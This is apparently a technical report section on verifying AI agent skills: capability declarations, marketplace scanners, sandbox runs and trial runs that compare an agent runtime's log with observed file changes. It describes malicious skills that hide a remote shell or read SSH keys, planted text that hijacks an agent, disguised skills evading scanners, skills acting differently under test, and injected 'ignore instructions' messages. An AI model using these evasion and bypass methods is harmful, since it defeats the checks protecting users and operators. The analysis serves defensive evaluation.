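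The other check was more favourable. Two people, one of them an author of the paper, independently reviewed 150 deviations. In 28 cases, at least one of them couldn't decide. In the remaining 122, the evidence supported between 87.7% and 97.5% of BIV's claims. The range reflects twelve cases in which they agreed on what the skill did but disagreed about which capability that was.

Both checks mainly concern *A*. The human reviewers decided whether a skill had a capability, but not whether its description failed to disclose it, so some reported under-declarations may be false. For example, a reader may assume that a skill described as posting to Slack uses a Slack key, while BIV may list the key as an undeclared credential. The quotation filter can create more false under-declarations, because each correct claim it removes from *D* makes a capability look undeclared.

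The count of over-declarations is even less reliable. Showing that a declared capability is absent requires finding every capability the skill has, and BIV misses about a third of them. Over-declarations in skills without code make up 28.7% of all deviations. These findings are based on prose alone, and neither check covered them.

The team also used BIV's evidence to detect malicious skills, with a language model as judge and an override for high-risk patterns. On a benchmark of 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills, this method had an F1 score of 0.949. F1 combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But the team had generated 360 of the malicious skills using published attack methods. On the part of the benchmark with the 44 real malicious skills, F1 fell to 0.68. BIV caught 28 of the 44, while the same language model without BIV's evidence caught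 14.

One of the real samples, a presentation-editing skill that declared only file access, shows how a signer's review could fail. Line 31 of a 38 KB JavaScript file decoded and ran a hidden string that opened a remote shell to an attacker's server every 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged the skill safe, even with BIV's evidence. Sonnet's stated reason was that the skill needed code evaluation for its core function. BIV's override caught the skill because the file combined encoded text with code evaluation, neither of which the skill had declared.

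Even then, the evidence for that line listed only code evaluation and base64, not the network connection that the decoded string would open. A static reading can miss part of *A* precisely when the author has hidden something. If a skill executes encoded text, the signer should refuse the attestation until somebody has decoded it.

### Why the two errors differ

Under-declaration makes the signer's attestation false, while over-declaration leaves it true but can make it uninformative. If *D* contains every capability with the broadest possible arguments, *A* is a subset of *D* whatever the skill does, so an honest signer can attest to that without reading the skill.

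Wu and colleagues argue that under-declaration is the operational risk, because a skill that silently reads credentials is more dangerous than one that never delivers a promised feature. That holds for a registry where declarations don't affect permissions. In Metere's scheme, however, declarations remove prompts, and the danger depends on how the skill acts.

For tool calls, over-declaration is the more dangerous error. If the sales-report skill tries to make a payment through a tool, a missing `pay` entry may still trigger a request for human approval, while an unneeded one lets the call run without approval. Even if the skill's own instructions never request a payment, an attacker who plants text in one of the sales files could use that permission. Under-declaration is worse for effects inside a script, because they don't pass through the gate and the signer's reading was the main chance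 to catch them.

Skill authors have a reason to declare more than a skill needs, because a missing entry may cause an interruption that annoys users, while an unnecessary one causes none. Metere's runtime guidelines don't require the list to be as short as possible.

Metere replies that over-declaration is "loud, contained, and surfaceable to operators by post-hoc diff". This is partly right, since an operator can read the manifest before loading the skill, and a payment entry in a sales-report skill should stand out. A careless under-declaration leaves no such entry for the operator to notice.

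It stands out less if most manifests contain entries the skill doesn't use, which may be the case judging by BIV's numbers. "Contained" is also a weak assurance here, because it means only that the skill stays within what its manifest declares, and over-declaration widens that limit.

The post-hoc diff compares the declared set with the capabilities in the audit log. After fifty sessions without a payment, the operator would see that the skill has never used `pay` and could sign a shorter manifest. This is good housekeeping, but it has several weaknesses as a safeguard:

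- It finds only permissions that nobody has used. If an attacker uses the spare `pay` entry, the log contains a payment, and `pay` drops out of the diff at the moment it does harm.
- An unused permission may still be necessary. A skill that archives old records each December has no deletions in its log for eleven months.
- Metere's formal definition compares the names of capabilities without their arguments. A skill that declares `fs.read` on the whole disk and reads one folder has used `fs.read`, so the diff finds no excess unless the operator also compares paths.
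- If the log covers only tool calls, the diff cannot tell whether a script used a capability.

Metere's reply therefore works for operators who read manifests critically and keep trimming them. It would be more convincing if the signer also had to attest that each entry is necessary. NVIDIA's question about whether permissions are limited to what the skill needs covers this.

### What current skill formats can declare

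Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, has no field for capabilities or permissions. The two permissions in the code-review example of Liu, Wang and colleagues have no equivalent among its six header fields:

| Field | What it can express about behaviour |
|---|---|
| `name` | Nothing beyond a label |
| `description` | What the skill does and when to use it, in prose |
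| `license` | Nothing |
| `compatibility` | Requirements in free text, such as "access to the internet" |
| `metadata` | Anything the author likes, with no agreed meaning |
| `allowed-tools` | Tools that are "pre-approved" to run; experimental |

Only `name` and `description` are mandatory. The official validator, `skills-ref`, checks that the header is valid and follows the naming rules, but doesn't compare it with the scripts. Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" when it came out. The lack of a field is also why BIV needs a language model to extract *D*, since most of what a skill declares is in ordinary sentences.

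In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field only removes permission prompts for the tools it lists. According to Anthropic's documentation, every tool remains callable while the skill is active, and the user's normal permission settings govern the unlisted tools. A skill with `allowed-tools: Read` can still ask to run a shell command, so the field doesn't declare the full set of tools a skill may use.

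Claude Code applies the field to skills in a project folder even if the user has never marked the folder as trusted. Anthropic warns that "a skill can grant itself broad tool access" and advises users to review the field before running Claude Code in someone else's repository. A skill can also bundle a script with a rule that pre-approves the exact command to run it, so the same author supplies both the code and the permission to run it without a prompt.

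From version 2.1.282, administrators can set Claude Code to ignore `allowed-tools` in project and personal skills, so the listed tools go through the organisation's rules and the usual prompts. Support also varies between products, as the specification warns. According to Anthropic's instructions, the field doesn't apply in its Agent SDK, a library for building agents.

Claude Code has a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, that does restrict a skill. It removes the listed tools while the skill is active, until the user's next message. This is closer to a real limit, but any tool the author forgets to list remains available. The field is also an extension outside the specification, and uploading a skill with this field to claude.ai fails with an error.

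Mistakes in the header can silently remove the restriction. Anthropic documents that Claude Code ignores any field it doesn't recognise, without reporting an error, so an author who writes `disallowed_tools` with an underscore gets no restriction. If the header's syntax is broken, the skill still loads, but with none of its fields set. Metere's loader would reject the manifest in either case.

An author could list capabilities under `metadata`, which accepts arbitrary keys. A reviewer could then compare the list with the code, and this may be the easiest way to meet NVIDIA's requirement that the header declare network, shell and file access. But the specification doesn't define what those keys mean, so a runtime would need its own code to read the list and enforce it.

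## Marketplace scans and sandbox runs: what a passed check shows

Public marketplaces vet skills mainly by scanning the package with software, then post a result such as "Pass" on the skill's page. Metere's scheme has no level for a passed scan, so a skill that has only passed a scan stays unverified.

### Where a scan fits among the four levels

A passed scan doesn't qualify a skill for the declared level, which requires a signer's attestation, the tested level, which requires a trial run among destructive agents, or the formal level, which requires a proof. Most scanners look for signs of malice or carelessness, but a skill that shows neither can still contact a host that its manifest omits.

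A signer can still use the scan report as evidence. It shows which lines to read first, and some rules check whether the declared permissions match the code, which is what the signer needs to know. NVIDIA's open-source scanner, SkillSpector, has one rule for code that uses a capability the skill doesn't declare (under-declaration) and another for declared permissions that no code uses (over-declaration).

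Metere lets an operator delegate level-setting to an automated pipeline, such as one that runs the trials for the tested level. An operator could also give a signing key to a pipeline that marks a skill as declared whenever a scan finds nothing, but the error rates of current scanners make this a bad idea.

### Rules, model judgement and sandbox runs

The sales-report skill, whose script also reads the user's SSH keys, shows how the methods differ.

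A rule-based scanner compares the skill's files with a list of suspicious patterns and reports each match with its location and severity. Simple rules search for text, such as the path of the SSH folder. Others parse the code and check whether data from a credential file reaches a network request. Signatures borrowed from antivirus software match known malware.

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* documentation lists 64 patterns in 16 categories and gives a scoring formula. Each critical finding adds 50 points, each high one 25, each medium one 10 and each low one 5. If the skill contains executable scripts, the total is multiplied by 1.3. A score up to 20 means "safe", a score up to 50 means "caution", and anything higher means "do not install". If the scanner found only the sales-report skill's access to SSH keys, a high-severity issue, the skill would score 25 × 1.3 = 32.5 and get a "caution".

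A skill without scripts that has one critical finding scores 50, which is also only a "caution". However, NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* advises blocking any release with a critical or high finding until somebody fixes or formally accepts the finding. An operator who relies on the score alone would therefore be more lenient than NVIDIA recommends.

A model-based scanner puts a skill's instructions and scripts into a prompt, often with a checklist of threats, and asks a language model for a verdict. The model can judge whether a sales report skill needs SSH keys, which a text pattern cannot do. But the model also reads what the skill's author wrote, so the author may include text meant to influence the verdict. SkillSpector's optional model stage has safeguards against this. NVIDIA says that with this stage, about 87% of the scanner's findings are correct (its precision),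 but the documentation does not describe the test behind the figure.

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine scanners. Five used only rules, one used only a model and three used both.

In a sandbox run, an agent uses the skill in an isolated environment while a monitor records its system calls, the requests by which programs ask the operating system to open files, start processes or connect to a network. SkillDetonate, the tool that Ji's team built, works as follows:

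1. It starts a coding agent in a container and has the agent carry out the skill.
2. When the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, the sandbox returns a unique marker instead of the contents.
3. The tool follows the marker through files, processes and the model's own text. It also has the agent carry out any new instructions that the skill writes during the run.
4. It raises an alarm if a marker reaches a network address outside an approved list, if the skill writes outside approved directories, or if it runs a program from an untrusted source.

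For the sales-report skill, SkillDetonate would raise an alarm if the marker for the SSH key left through the script's network connection. The markers mainly prevent false alarms. Without them, SkillDetonate still caught 95.8% of the attacks in a synthetic test, but its false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16% because harmless skills also touch sensitive files and the network.

SkillDetonate's limits come from a general policy instead of the skill's manifest, so a skill can pass the run and still have undeclared effects that the policy allows. The approved lists are configurable, so an operator could fill them in from the manifest, which would bring the run closer to a test of containment.

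### NVIDIA's publication pipeline

NVIDIA combines scanning with other checks before it publishes a skill in its own catalogue. NVIDIA describes these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Evidence produced |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Software checks the format, licence and personal data, and runs SkillSpector | Scan report |
| Deduplication | Software compares the skill with others in the catalogue | Overlap report |
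| Live evaluation | Agents attempt the same tasks in a sandbox with and without the skill | Benchmark scores |
| Skill card | The author documents the skill's purpose, owner and risks, and a reviewer checks the card | Skill card |
| Signing | NVIDIA signs the skill directory | Detached signature |

The sandbox stage measures usefulness. A skill that improves the agent's reports and also copies a key could score well, so a good benchmark result is not evidence of containment.

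NVIDIA originally defined "NVIDIA-verified" skills as catalogued, scanned, signed and documented with a skill card. Live evaluation was still to come, but the pipeline's current instructions require it. The skill card starts as the author's own account, so the user depends on how well somebody checked it. The announcement therefore goes too far in suggesting that the card makes manual auditing unnecessary at each installation.

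The signature covers every file in the skill directory, but SkillSpector examines only some of them in the pipeline. A valid signature therefore doesn't show that SkillSpector examined every signed file. NVIDIA's example command for checking the signature ignores unsigned files, so it probably wouldn't reject a skill if somebody had added a file after signing.

None of this gives the skill one of Metere's levels, because a signer would still have to write a manifest and attest to its declared set.

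### ClawHub's scanners

ClawHub began with malware scanning through VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus engines. OpenClaw described the process when it announced the partnership:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into a ZIP file and computes a hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents.
2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If the database has no existing analysis, ClawHub uploads the package.
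3. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model, reads the instructions and any scripts and resources they refer to, then summarises what the skill does.
4. ClawHub automatically approves a skill with a "benign" verdict. It attaches a warning to a suspicious skill and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. It scans all active skills again every day.

OpenClaw warned in the same announcement that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". It noted that harmful instructions written in ordinary language wouldn't trigger a virus signature.

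The set of scanners has changed several times. According to Unit 42, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, were the main checks from February to May 2026, and ClawHub announced its partnership with NVIDIA on 1 June. OpenClaw said it added SkillSpector because malware scanning was "a relatively solved problem", unlike the risks particular to agents. IT Brief New Zealand reports that an OpenAI Codex agent then received the results of OpenClaw's static analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector before ClawScan weighed them. In a mid-2026 version of *Security Audits*, OpenClaw demoted VirusTotal to "telemetry". The newer version replaces it with A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent.

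On this newer page, "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk. ClawHub hides low-confidence findings from the public summary, so a skill can pass with findings that the reader never sees. The page also gives a separate risk level for how much power the skill has. A publishing skill may have a medium risk level and a status of "Review" without being malicious.

ClawScan checks whether the skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together. A signer at the declared level faces a similar question, but ClawScan compares the skill with what a user would reasonably expect, not with a fixed list of capabilities. ClawHub's *Openclaw Skill Scanner* (2026), an audit page from May, notes that ClawScan doesn't execute the skill. A pass there was therefore a judgement about the skill's files, made without observing its behaviour.

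The scanners often disagree. According to OpenClaw figures quoted by IT Brief UK, all three scanners in one ClawHub dataset flagged the same skills in only 468 cases, or 0.69%. For 81.9% of the positive findings, only one of the three scanners flagged the skill, and no two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. *Context Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, skills.sh. All five flagged only 33 of those skills, although at least one scanner flagged 19.29% of skills overall.

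Some disagreement is reasonable because a malware scanner and a permissions checker look for different problems, but it means that a skill's result depends heavily on which scanners the marketplace chose. Even when scanners agree on a pass, the skill may be malicious. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR Security found a malicious skill still listed on skills.sh with three passed audits.

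### How often scanners are right

*MalSkillBench* is one of the largest tests of these tools. It includes the 703 real malicious skills described earlier, 27 samples from scanners' own test suites, and 3,214 skills that its team generated to cover a wider range of attacks. The team ran each generated skill in a sandbox for up to six minutes and kept it only if a system trace or a language model confirmed the intended behaviour. Two researchers reviewed 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label. For harmless skills, the team used 4,000 of the most downloaded on ClawHub.

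Six of the twelve scanner configurations show the range of results:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with model | Rules and model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
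| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners that caught most attacks also flagged many popular, apparently harmless skills. VirusTotal had a very low false-positive rate, partly because the harmless skills in the test had already passed ClawHub's screening, which then included VirusTotal. Its detection rate may not apply to ClawHub's former process, because the benchmark lists VirusTotal as a multi-engine scan, while ClawHub relied on Code Insight's verdict.

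VirusTotal's detection rate was 21.6% on the full benchmark but 87.9% on the real malicious skills alone. Most of those real skills delivered known kinds of malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of that group. It caught only 3 of the 33 real skills that stole credentials by other means. A marketplace that judged VirusTotal by its results on a recent campaign would greatly overestimate how well it detects a different kind of attack.

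Attacks written entirely as instructions were harder to detect than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 74.8% of attacks in instructions and 99.2% of those in code, while Cisco's rules caught 18.7% and 46.9%, respectively. Since most published skills have no scripts, a marketplace cannot treat the instructions as a minor part of the check.

The same scanner can also perform very differently from one test to another. *MaliciousSkillBench*, a separate benchmark with a similar name, ran scanners at fixed settings on skills from sources it had held out. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found that SkillSpector's static stage caught none of the malicious ones and flagged 0.55% of the harmless ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used one set of skills to choose how many findings should count as an alarm, then tested Cisco's default scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Ji's team tested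 the same product on 622 of the real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench*. Cisco's results without a language model were:

| Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *MalSkillBench*, all skills | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| *MalSkillBench*, real malicious skills only | About 15–23% | No harmless skills in this subset |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
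| Ji and colleagues, real malicious skills | 98.6% | 2%, on a separate synthetic benchmark |

The second and last rows use mostly the same malicious skills, so the choice of samples cannot explain the gap of more than 75 percentage points between them. The teams probably used different configurations or different rules for what counts as an alarm. A claim that a skill passed Cisco's scanner therefore means little without the version, settings and threshold.

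Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't reliably reduce false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, a small local model raised the number of harmless skills that Cisco's scanner flagged from 33 to 40 out of 60. It also lowered the share of malicious skills caught from 91% to 85%. In *MalSkillBench*, a different model greatly improved detection but nearly quadrupled false alarms.

These tests mostly cover attacks not adapted to a particular scanner. When Ji's team disguised 1,613 malicious skills, most of the disguised versions passed most of the scanners tested. The team concluded that static scanning is "hygiene", useful for removing obvious malware with little effort but too weak a basis for deciding whether to trust a skill.

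### What a sandbox run catches and misses

SkillDetonate did better against disguised skills. Ji's team tested it on 150 synthetic attacks, each in its original form and two disguised forms, and it caught 96.7% of the 450 versions. It raised false alarms on three of 150 harmless versions (2%), but these were three versions each of only 50 skills, so the false-positive rate is a rough estimate.

SkillDetonate caught an average of 87.3% of the 622 real malicious skills across their original and disguised forms. Ji's team had excluded another 81 real skills because it could not reproduce their attacks in a Linux sandbox. If a marketplace used the same sandbox and those skills passed, the detection rate would fall to about 77%. Most of the real skills also came from a few campaigns, so the 87% is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

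In the same test, Cisco's rules caught 98.6% of undisguised real malware, while the sandbox caught 87.6%. The rules took about 21 seconds per skill, compared with 153 for the sandbox. These results are a good reason to run both. Scanning 100,000 skills with SkillDetonate would take about 4,250 machine-hours, which a large marketplace could spread over many machines.

The sandbox usually missed an attack because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it, which left nothing to record. A user's agent with a different model might follow it. Other attacks needed an online server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few exceeded the 15-minute limit. A skill may also behave differently if it detects a test environment. A pass means that no forbidden effect occurred in that run, with that model and those files.

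The recording can be more useful to a signer than the verdict. It lists files the skill opened and hosts it contacted, which the signer can compare with the manifest. Any undeclared effect in the recording disproves containment, even if it doesn't look malicious, but finding none does not prove containment because the run may have missed part of the skill's behaviour.

### What an alarm or a pass means when malware is rare

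The chance that a flagged skill is malicious depends on the base rate (the share of all scanned skills that are malicious) as well as on detection rates.

Suppose 160 of a marketplace's 100,000 skills are malicious, a rate close to the lower bound that Liu and colleagues found on two marketplaces. As *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out, Liu's team ran only the skills that static checks had selected, so malware that those checks missed never reached the sandbox.

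A sandbox with a 97% detection rate would catch about 155 of the 160 malicious skills. With a 2% false-positive rate, it would also flag about 1,997 of the 99,840 harmless ones. Only 155 of the 2,152 alarms, about 7%, would be correct. The table repeats the calculation with the 87% detection rate for real malicious skills. Ji's team included no harmless skills in that test, so the 2% false-positive rate again comes from the synthetic test.

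| Result for 100,000 skills | 97% detection | 87% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 155 | 139 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,997 | 1,997 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| Malicious skills that pass | 5 | 21 |
| Harmless skills that pass | 97,843 | 97,843 |
| Malicious share of passes | 1 in 20,400 | 1 in 4,700 |

The lower detection rate barely changes the chance that a flagged skill is malicious, but it roughly quadruples the number of malicious skills that pass. At either rate, an alarm is a reason for a person to look at the skill. Automatically removing every flagged skill would remove about 13 or 14 harmless ones for each malicious one.

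The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which is estimated from only three false alarms among 150 harmless versions. If those versions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.4% to 5.7%. At 97% detection, between about 3% and 27% of alarms would then be real.

A pass lowers the risk that a skill is malicious, but by much less when the scanner is less sensitive. Before the scan, 1 skill in 625 is malicious. A pass reduces that risk by a factor of about 33 if the scanner detects 97% of malicious skills, and by 7.5 if it detects 87%. With VirusTotal's results on the full *MalSkillBench*, about 1 in 800 skills that pass would be malicious, which is hardly better than not scanning.

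The low risk after a pass also depends on malware being rare in the marketplace. At the 11.9% rate that Koi found on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, with 87% detection and 2% false positives, about 1 in 57 skills that passed would still be malicious. An unscanned skill chosen at random from the marketplace with 160 malicious skills per 100,000 would be less likely to be malicious, at 1 in 625.

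## The tested level: what passing the trial runs shows

To reach the tested level, a skill must have a signer's declaration and pass a series of trial runs. The trials check whether the runtime's log matches what happened to a set of test files, which sandbox malware scans don't do. Metere calls this check the biconditional criterion.

### The biconditional criterion

The trial uses a corpus, a finite set of objects that the agents can change, such as a folder of files. Let *O* be the changes observed between the start and end of a run, and *E* the log records of irreversible calls that the runtime approved and executed successfully. The checker reduces every entry in both to an operation and a target, such as "delete `minutes.txt`". The run passes if

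*O* = *E*

as multisets, which means that order doesn't matter but repeats do.

Suppose the corpus has three files: `budget.txt`, `minutes.txt` and `audit.txt`. In both runs below, the runtime approves one call to overwrite `budget.txt` and one to delete `minutes.txt`.

| Run | Observed changes (*O*) | Executed records (*E*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | overwrite `budget.txt`, delete `minutes.txt` | overwrite `budget.txt`, delete `minutes.txt` | Pass |
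| B | overwrite `budget.txt`, delete `audit.txt` | overwrite `budget.txt`, delete `minutes.txt` | Fail |

In run B, the deletion removed the wrong file, so *O* contains a deletion that is missing from the log, and *E* contains a deletion that never happened. Run A passes because the log records both calls, even though the agents destroyed the contents of two of the three files.

Metere lists four faults that the criterion detects:

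| Fault | What happened | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Gate bypass | Something changed the corpus without going through the gate | A change without a record |
| Forged record | The log reports an action that never took place | A record without a change |
| Silent failure | The runtime logged an approved call as executed, but the call had no effect | A record without a change |
| Wrong target | The runtime approved a call for one target, and the effect landed on another | One of each |

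The mismatch doesn't always identify the fault, since a forged record and a silent failure look the same. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) also describes silent failure differently, as a call that changes something, then fails and leaves an error record. *E* excludes error records, so this kind of failure looks like a bypass. An operator can reject a skill on the mismatch alone but needs the rest of the log to find the cause.

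Metere claims that a pass rules out all four faults, but two of them can cancel out. If something bypasses the gate to delete a file and the log contains a forged record of the same deletion, *O* equals *E*. The checker could catch this by requiring a matching request and decision for each executed record, but the criterion doesn't include that requirement.

He acknowledges four other limits:

- The criterion ignores content. If the runtime approves adding one line to a file and the agent adds a different line, the run passes.
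- Reading a file changes nothing, so an agent can read a secret and leak it through a channel that neither the corpus nor the log covers.
- *O* includes changes made by anyone. If a user saves a document in the same folder during the run, the checker finds a change without a record.
- An attacker's action may overlap with an approved one on the same target, and the checker cannot tell whose action it observed.

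The checker may also fail to distinguish between different operations. According to Metere's account of the implementation, it compares capabilities and targets, and the capability `fs.write.irrev` covers deleting, overwriting and truncating. Deleting a file when only an overwrite was approved would therefore pass.

Some harmless runs also fail if the definition is read literally. *E* contains only irreversible calls, so an ordinary edit that the undo buffer has committed counts as a change without a record. An email has the opposite problem, because it leaves a record but changes none of the test files. To test the sales-report skill, an operator would need a test mailbox in the corpus and a rule for reversible edits. Both are feasible, but Metere doesn't specify them.

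### How the trial works

Metere's setup starts with *N* small files whose names resemble corporate documents, such as compliance reports and meeting notes. The operator records a hash of each file. *K* agents, each driven by a language model, get prompts that push them towards destructive actions:

- A "cleaner" proposes deleting stale files.
- A "consolidator" merges files by editing them in place.
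- An "auditor" edits records to mark them as audited.
- A "critic" supports whichever destructive action is under discussion.

The prompts contain nothing about the gate's rules. In each of *R* rounds, every agent emits one tool call. Afterwards, the operator hashes the files again and compares the changes with the log. Nobody has to grade the agents' output, so anyone with the same files and log reaches the same verdict.

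A skill qualifies as tested if the criterion holds in every round, and the result applies only to the exact version tested. However, Metere sets no minimum for *N*, *K*, *R* or the number of runs. The agents are presumably meant to load the skill and follow its instructions, but his setup has no step for loading it, and he doesn't say which tasks they should attempt. A pipeline that barely uses the skill could therefore sign the same level as one that exercises every instruction.

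### The 27,000 runs with planted faults

In the larger of his two experiments, Metere varied the number of files (10, 50 or 200), agents (2, 4 or 8) and rounds (5, 10 or 25), which gives 27 settings. For each setting, he ran 200 random seeds in each of five scenarios, one clean and one for each of four faults, for a total of 27,000 runs. Halfway through each faulty run, his program wrote to a file outside the gate, added a false record, made an approved call do nothing, or redirected an approved call to another file.

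The checker passed all 5,400 clean runs and flagged all 21,600 runs with a planted fault.

This is good evidence that the code compares the two multisets correctly, but it cannot show much more. Each planted fault makes *O* and *E* differ by design, so a correct comparison will always detect it. Metere describes the criterion as "mechanical within its detection envelope".

The agents were probably scripted too, since the experiment comprised 1.68 million agent turns, Metere names no language model for it, and anyone can reproduce a run from its seed. If they were, the experiment didn't test how language models behave when they try to get around the gate.

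In the "clean" runs, the agents read files and also made destructive, irreversible changes to them. The broker approved every irreversible call. These runs passed because the log was accurate, whether or not anyone would have wanted the changes.

### The chat messages from ten models

For the other experiment, Metere had ten language models write chat messages for Discord and Telegram. Of these, 4,908 were harmless and 4,816 were supposed to represent one of the four faults. He passed all of them through three configurations:

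| Configuration | Adversarial messages blocked (recall) | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Open-source enclawed | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| Full deployment, with a monitor for unusual behaviour | 80.2% | 0.6% |

OpenClaw scored zero because it has no filter for outgoing messages and no log to compare with. The result confirms that these features are missing, which Metere had already established by searching OpenClaw's source code.

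Metere calls the ten models "families", but five of them are versions of Llama. Four of the ten also contributed almost nothing, mostly because they hit usage limits. In his fuller account of the same test program, he reports 800 adversarial messages from each of the other six, which makes 4,800, or all but 16 of the total.

Metere attributes the missing 24% to the models that wrote the messages. Some refused, some produced malformed output, and some wrote harmless messages, so enclawed had nothing to catch. He reports 100% recall on messages that did contain a fault.

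The explanation is partly right. Llama 3.2 3B refused every request in three of the four categories. These refusals account for 600 of the roughly 1,140 messages that open-source enclawed let through, and blocking them would have been an error.

The 100% figure is much less informative, because it partly follows from how Metere counts. He treats a message as a real attack if enclawed blocked it or if it matches a separate, broader list of patterns. Every blocked message therefore counts as a success, while an attack that enclawed lets through counts as a miss only if it matches the list. Otherwise, it is left out of the calculation.

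A later change to the filter shows how this can hide misses. Metere added five patterns for secrets such as API keys, corrected another, and repeated the test with four models. Blocked messages rose from 257.5 (an average over two channels) to 295 out of 400. Recall was 100% before and after the change.

Some of the newly blocked messages contained fake keys too short to work, so missing them had done no harm. But the old filter also missed keys joined to the text before them, and a real key could appear that way. The increase may partly be due to chance, since the repeat apparently used new messages. Only the increase for Llama 3.1 8B, from 38 to 61 blocked messages out of 100, is clearly too large to be due to chance alone.

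If open-source enclawed had already blocked every real attack, the extra 3.9 percentage points that the behavioural monitor appears to add in the full deployment must come from refusals and other failed attempts. In a separate speed test, the monitor flagged 85% to 100% of harmless messages because they arrived too quickly.

Most of this experiment didn't test the biconditional criterion at all:

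| Category | What the message contained | What detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate bypass | An order to ignore instructions, with text imitating the markers between system and user messages | Text patterns |
| Forged record | Ordinary text; the test program added a false log record | The biconditional criterion |
| Silent failure | A fake secret, such as an API key | Text patterns |
| Wrong target | An email address and phone number in a supposedly misdirected broadcast | Text patterns |

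Metere acknowledges that three of the categories test message content. These tests have little in common with the faults the categories are named after. For example, a message containing an API key is a different problem from an approved call that silently failed.

The pooled recall therefore combines the results of a log check and text filters. If the checker caught every forged record, the filters blocked about 68% of the other adversarial messages, including the refusals.

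### What a pass shows about a skill

Both experiments tested the checker and the filters, not a skill. The faults came either from the test program, which altered files, the log or a call's destination, or from chat messages sent straight to the filters. An operator who wants to know whether a particular skill is safe has to run new trials with that skill.

Those trials could reject only a few kinds of bad skill. A skill that makes the model delete files through ordinary tool calls leaves an accurate log, so it passes if the broker approves the calls. Silent failures and wrong targets usually result from faults in the runtime or the services it calls, and forging a record requires write access to the log. A bypass, in which a bundled script changes files directly, is the fault most likely to come from the skill itself.

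The main advantage over the declared level is that trial runs can reveal unrecorded actions that a signer missed. Suppose the sales-report script deletes an old spreadsheet without calling a file tool. A signer might overlook that line, but if the script runs during the trial and the spreadsheet is in the corpus, the checker will find a deletion without a record.

The same check would also reject a legitimate script that saves its report in the test folder, because the gate records only the call that starts the script. The operator could exclude the output folder from the corpus, but then the trial would miss harmful changes there. Neither setup would detect the script reading the user's SSH keys, because reading changes no files.

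The criterion doesn't include the declared set either. A skill whose manifest lists only `fs.read` can delete a file during the trial and still pass if the broker approves the deletion and the runtime logs it. Metere's work on formal verification defines containment as a separate property. It also includes a bounded solver search for runs that break the biconditional criterion.

### What the gate adds

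The gate can supply the missing comparison with the declared set if the operator sets the broker to deny every irreversible call outside that set during the trial. Every executed record then falls within the declared set. If the run passes, every observed change has an executed record, so it also falls within the set. Together, the broker and the criterion establish containment for irreversible changes to those test files in those runs.

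The argument fails if the broker approves everything, as it did in the 27,000 runs. It also fails if the broker denies everything, because the agents then make no irreversible changes through the gate, and an empty log matches an unchanged folder. Metere leaves the choice of broker policy to the operator. An attestation for the tested level should therefore state which policy the trial used, but the manifest has no field for it.

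After a skill reaches the tested level, the runtime repeats the comparison during each live session, between rounds, and aborts the session if it finds a mismatch. This can limit damage from a script that misbehaves only on the user's machine, but it covers only objects the runtime monitors and can't prevent the first unrecorded change. A colleague's edit to a shared folder could also end the session.

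Metere's enclawed has a separate check for network access that does use the manifest. It covers extensions, the program's add-on modules, and records a violation whenever one contacts a host that its manifest doesn't list. In strict mode, enclawed refuses to load any extension that declares network access but is below the tested level, whereas the skill scheme has no graded rule of this kind.

The network check works only inside enclawed's JavaScript process. Metere warns that it doesn't cover external programs started by an extension, such as `curl`, or native modules that make system calls directly. A Python script started as a separate process would also bypass it. He recommends adding network controls in the operating system.

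Even with these measures, reads and the content of approved writes and messages remain unchecked. An overly broad manifest also weakens the result, because more deletions then fall within the declared set.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a skill fails in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

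(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, *p* is approximately 3/*n* when *n* is large. The table gives the exact bounds.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 (one setting and scenario in the large experiment) | 1.5% |
| 5,400 (all settings for one scenario) | 0.055% |

Metere uses a slightly different method, the Wilson interval, which gives bounds of about 1.9% for 200 runs and 0.07% for 5,400. With either method, ten runs of a skill without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in five.

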